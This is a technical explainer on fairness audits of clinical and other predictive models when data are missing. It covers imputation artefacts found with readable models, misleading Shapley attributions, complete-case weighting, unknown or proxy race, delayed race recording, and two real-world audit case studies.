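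Finally, the auditor repeats the comparison with several ways of filling gaps. In the intensive care models that Jeanselme and colleagues built, changing the filling method sharply raised the false negative rate for Black patients while the overall AUC hardly changed. If the audit's result changes with the method, it depends on an assumption about the missing values, and the auditor can't tell from this test which assumption is right.

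Here are the results for the three hospitals. The last two rows show the score minus the actual rate of illness, so a positive number means the score is too high. The repeat with different fills isn't included because these models use only the mask.

| Test | Equal rates | Unequal rates | Unrecorded illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values, group 1 and group 2 | 20%, 50% | 20%, 50% | 20%, 50% |
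| AUC for predicting group from the mask | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Change in score when a test is deleted | 0 | +6.6 points | −20 points |
| Same change with group as an input | 0 | 0 | −20 points |
| Error for untested patients, recorded labels | 0, 0 | +14.3, −5.7 points | 0, 0 |
| Error for untested patients, true illness | 0, 0 | +14.3, −5.7 points | −20, −20 points |

### Readable models

Some problems are easier to find by looking at what a model has learned about each feature. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, did this with explainable boosting machines, which draw a curve for each feature and add up the results:

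score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

A person can plot each curve f and check whether it makes medical sense. The curves come from many small decision trees, so they can have sharp steps and spikes.

In a model of deaths in intensive care, one curve showed the risk for each value of the P/F ratio, which measures how well the lungs move oxygen into the blood. Risk fell as the ratio rose, as expected, but it also dropped sharply at about 323 before rising again. The ratio was missing for 60% of patients, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, 323.6. Doctors tend to skip this measurement when a patient is clearly getting enough oxygen, so most of those patients were at low risk. The dip hardly affected the model's accuracy, but a patient with a measured ratio of 323 would get a low risk score despite being at elevated risk. If doctors measure the ratio more often in one group,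 more of that group's patients are exposed to this error.

In a pneumonia dataset, heart rate was missing for 91% of patients, apparently because it was normal, and the missing values were recorded as zero. No patient had a recorded rate between 38 and 125. The model predicted the lowest risk for patients with a heart rate of zero and a raised risk for anyone in the normal range. Previous users of the data hadn't noticed the problem. The model would work while normal heart rates went unrecorded, but would overestimate patients' risk if staff began recording them. Chen and colleagues corrected the model by redrawing its risk curve for normal heart rates.

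They also wrote a program that looks for a spike at each feature's average, and it flagged 4 of 13 features in the intensive care data. More elaborate ways of filling gaps were not necessarily safer. Two methods that estimate a missing P/F ratio from other features gave values well below what healthy lungs would produce. This lowered the predicted risk for patients who really had low ratios, and affected a wider range of patients than filling with the average did.

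Readable models can also help explain why values are missing. Chen and colleagues used the rest of the record to predict whether each test was missing. For sodium, the AUC was at least 0.98, and the best predictor was whether bilirubin was also missing. A comprehensive blood panel includes both tests, while a basic panel includes only sodium, so a patient with a bilirubin result nearly always has a sodium result. An auditor can add the protected trait to such a model. If the trait no longer affects the prediction once the model includes symptoms and the type of panel, those probably account for the difference in testing between groups.

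These curves describe the readable model, and the deployed model may have learned something different from the same data, so a spike is a reason to check the deployed model's scores near that value.

### Attribution scores

Many organisations explain a complex model with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. An input's share is how much adding it changes the prediction, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) calculates these values by training a model on each combination of inputs.

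The method can hide the use of a gap when an indicator and a filled value contain the same information. Take an untested patient at the hospital with unequal rates, where the average risk is 20%. Suppose the model has a missingness indicator for lactate and a lactate column whose blanks all contain 1.8137, a number that no laboratory result matches. Either input identifies the patient as untested, so either one alone gives a score of 24.3%, and so do both together. The indicator's share is:

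½ × (24.3 − 20) + ½ × (24.3 − 24.3) ≈ 2.1 points

The first term is for the order in which the indicator is added first, and the second is for the order in which the lactate column is added first and has already supplied the information. The lactate column also gets 2.1 points, so a reader of the explanation would probably think that half of the effect came from the patient's lactate level, which nobody measured. If ten tests from the same blood sample each have an indicator and a filled value, the 4.3 points are split among 20 inputs, about 0.2 each, and the gap can look unimportant.

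Adding the shares of the indicators and filled values gives the right total for an untested patient, but for a tested patient, the lactate column's share mixes the effect of the result's value with the effect of having a result. The deletion test avoids this problem because it changes the indicator and the filled value together.

Vo and colleagues found that Shapley values change with the method used to fill gaps, and that the method giving the most accurate predictions doesn't always give the most accurate Shapley values. They also warn that running XGBoost directly on data with gaps can seriously distort explanations compared with filling the gaps first. An auditor should be careful with that advice, because if the deployed model sends blanks down their own branch, filling them first would mean explaining a different model. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing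 Features* (2026) considers data from several sites, some of which never record certain features. Filling the gaps gave squared errors up to 3.1 times those of methods that didn't.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that even when Shapley values are calculated exactly, a feature with no bearing on a prediction can have a non-zero value and a feature that matters can have a value of zero. A small value for a missing-data indicator is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use the gap.

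### Audits that use only complete records

The data used in an audit can also have gaps. If the auditor deletes every record with a gap, the remaining people may not represent the people the model will score.

Zhang and Long (2021), in *Assessing Fairness in the Presence of Missing Data*, studied this problem for audits that know everyone's group but lack some features or outcomes. They measured the difference in accuracy between two groups, using only complete records. To correct for the missing people, they gave each record a weight proportional to 1 / P(complete), so that a person with a one in four chance of a complete record counts twice as much as someone with a one in two chance. They proved that, with high probability:

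error in the estimated difference ≤ sum over groups of (mismatch + sampling error)

The mismatch is the distance between the weighted complete records and the whole group, and it disappears if the weights are right. The sampling error shrinks as the number of complete records grows, so the smaller group usually contributes more of it.

This bound can be loose. In a simulation with 50,000 people in each group, the bound put the difference between 0 and 25 points, when the true figure was about 13. Zhang and Long also deleted values from COMPAS, a dataset of Florida defendants' records, and estimated the difference in accuracy between men and women. The table shows the average error in points.

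| Weights | MCAR | MAR | MNAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| True chance of a complete record | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Estimated by logistic regression | 1.2 | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| Estimated by a support vector machine | 1.4 | 46.5 | 9.6 |

Weighting helped under MAR when a suitable model was used to estimate the weights, but a poorly chosen model made the result useless. Under MNAR, no estimated weights helped much, because the chance of a record being complete depended on the missing values.

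The same correction can work when the trait itself is missing, as long as people with otherwise identical records are equally likely to have the trait recorded, whatever their group. This condition would not hold if some people withheld their race because they expected discrimination.

### People of unknown group

Many organisations don't know the race of everyone they assess. The simplest response is to leave people whose race is unknown out of the audit, but this can reverse the audit's result. Suppose a model screens 1,000 sick patients from each of two groups, and the auditor accepts a difference of up to 5 percentage points in false negative rates.

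| Sick patients missed | Group 1 | Group 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race recorded | 160 of 800 (20%) | 110 of 500 (22%) | 2 points |
| Race not recorded | 60 of 200 (30%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 20 points |
| Everyone | 220 of 1,000 (22%) | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 14 points |

An auditor who drops patients of unknown race finds a difference of 2 points and passes the model, although the true difference is 14 points. Patients whose race is missing may also lack the values the model needs, for example because they visit rarely, so the audit leaves out the people whom gaps affect most.

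The auditor can see that the model missed 310 of the 700 patients of unknown race (44%), compared with 21% of the others, but can't see the split between groups in the middle row. Reporting patients of unknown race as a separate category would at least give a warning. The auditor can also calculate the largest possible differences between the groups. If all 310 missed patients belonged to group 2 and the other 390 to group 1, the false negative rate would be 38 points higher in group 2. The opposite split would make it 30 points higher in group 1. If the auditor knew from another source that each group had 1,000 sick patients, the range would narrow to between 26 points higher in group 2 and 14 points higher in group 1, which is still too wide to show which group has the higher rate.

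Some organisations have no data on race. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that knows applicants' savings and occupations but not their ethnicity. A census shows how ethnicity relates to occupation. The researchers find every combination of savings, occupation and ethnicity that fits both sources, then calculate the range of possible differences in approval rates. In 25,000 simulated cases, the range always contained the true value. The average of the possible values was right overall, but its errors in individual cases had a standard deviation of 15 points. The simulations used only three yes/no variables. A census also doesn't show whose bank records have gaps, so this method can connect gaps to ethnicity only through a shared variable such as occupation.

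### Guesses from names and addresses

American lenders generally may not collect race for loans other than mortgages, so regulators and lenders often estimate it from surnames and addresses. The standard formula is:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / (sum of the same product for every race)

It assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live, which is wrong when relatives live near each other.

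*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that when an auditor assigns each person to a group on this basis, each assigned group includes people from other groups, and their results are mixed into its measured result. Suppose the true false negative rates are 22% for group 1 and 36% for group 2, as in the table above. If 20% of the people assigned to group 2 really belong to group 1, and 5% of those assigned to group 1 really belong to group 2, the measured rates are 22.7% and 33.2%. The measured difference is then 10.5 points instead of 14.

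This calculation assumes that the wrongly assigned people are typical of their true group. They often aren't, because the errors depend on where people live, which is also related to their income and health. Xin and colleagues found such a pattern in car insurance premiums in North Carolina, and they cite mortgage studies in which estimated race made differences look larger than they were. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) likewise warns that weak proxies can make bias look smaller or larger than it is.

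Keeping each person's group probabilities preserves more information than assigning them to the most likely group. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) tested this on differences in income by race in the Adult census data. Assigning people to single groups removed more than half of the signal for one combination of group differences and about a tenth for another.

*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) gives two ways to estimate the difference between groups from the probabilities, and the true difference can lie between the two estimates. Suppose 1,000 sick patients live in an area where each has an 80% chance of belonging to group 2, and another 1,000 live in an area where the chance is 20%.

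| Sick patients missed | 80% area | 20% area |
|---|---|---|
| Group 2 | 320 of 800 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Group 1 | 48 of 200 (24%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Everyone | 368 of 1,000 (36.8%) | 220 of 1,000 (22%) |

The auditor sees only the last row. One estimate counts each patient in the first area as 0.8 of a person in group 2 and 0.2 of a person in group 1, does the reverse in the second area, and gives a difference of 8.9 points. The other fits a straight line to the rate, which rises by 14.8 points as the probability goes from 20% to 80%. That would be 24.7 points from 0% to 100%. The true difference, 17.2 points, lies between the two estimates.

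This works here because the model misses more of group 2 within each area and, within each group, more of the people in the 80% area. If these two patterns went in opposite directions, the true value could lie outside the range. An auditor who knows the race of even a small sample can check both patterns. In voter records, this approach gave ranges up to 5.5 times narrower than earlier methods did.

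When an audit guesses patients' race from their names and addresses, a misspelt surname can spoil the guess and also prevent the hospital from linking the patient's records. The audit is then most likely to put people in the wrong group, or drop them, when their records have gaps.

### Race recorded late

Sometimes an organisation learns a person's race only after the audit. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) examined 5.3 million American primary care patients whose race eventually appeared in their records. For 73% it appeared late, and for more than half it took at least 60 days. White patients had more delays than average and Hispanic patients had fewer. Patients with delays were also older and less healthy.

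The researchers reconstructed what an audit would have found at the end of the first quarter of 2018, when race was recorded for only 59% of the patients it covered. They compared rates of illness, testing and other care rather than a model's errors. For HbA1c, a diabetes test, the early figures were wrong by an average of 4.8 points for each racial group, but the differences between groups were wrong by only 1.3 points. The early figures were too low in every group, so much of the error cancelled out when groups were compared.

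The errors from missing race data didn't always cancel out. In Arkansas, the early figures showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients. With three more years of race data, the difference for the same quarter was more than 5 points. In individual practices, 13% of the early estimates were wrong by more than 10 points. Estimating race from names and addresses brought each group's figures closer to the truth, but it significantly improved estimates of the differences between groups for only three of the six conditions and procedures.

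An auditor can deal with delays in recording race by repeating the audit on the same decisions once more people's race is on record. Gosciak and colleagues warn that an organisation could otherwise benefit from these delays, deliberately or not, by having its audit early. Their study leaves out the roughly 11% of patients whose race was never recorded.

### Two audits in practice

In Europe, the difficulty is often legal. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to monitor hiring software, designed with InfoJobs, a recruitment platform with more than 10 million candidates. The EU's AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release, but the researchers read its exception for using sensitive data to detect bias as covering only development. On that reading, using such data after release requires the candidate's explicit consent under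 data protection law, and candidates may not feel free to refuse a possible employer.

They propose that an independent organisation ask candidates for this information after the candidates learn the result of their application. The platform and the organisation then use multi-party computation, a form of cryptography that lets them calculate results for each group without sharing their data with each other. The same technique could count missing values by group, since the platform has the mask and the organisation has the trait. It can't make up for candidates who decline to answer. He and colleagues expect small and unrepresentative samples, and recommend that the software show how many candidates each result needs to be reliable.

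An American audit shows how quickly the sample can shrink. Anterior sells software for prior authorization, in which a health insurer decides in advance whether to cover a treatment. The software recommends either approving a request or sending it to a person. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026), the company compared the software's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases. It then compared error rates between groups and treated differences of up to 5 percentage points as acceptable.

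The company used only the sex and race stated in patients' medical documents and left out patients whose documents didn't state them. Sex was available in 6,505 cases, but race in only 920. The software was wrong in 6.7% of cases for non-white patients and 7.3% for white patients. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −4.8 to 3.7 points, just inside the limit. But an audit of this size would have only about a 51% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, and the intervals crossed the limit after adjustment for the type of treatment and another trait. Selvaraj and colleagues rightly call the result for race inconclusive.

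The confidence interval also doesn't account for the 87% of cases without a recorded race. If both groups were equally likely to have race on record, a 6-point difference among those cases would push the overall difference above 5 points, despite the difference of only 0.6 points among the 920.

The comparison with nurses is also limited as an audit of gaps because the nurses worked from the same documents as the software. If a patient's file lacks a test result that the insurer requires, both may send the request for further review, and the audit counts the software as correct. If one group's files are more often incomplete, its members could wait longer for treatment while the error rates stay equal between groups. To detect this, the company would have to compare how often each group's requests go to further review because a document is missing.
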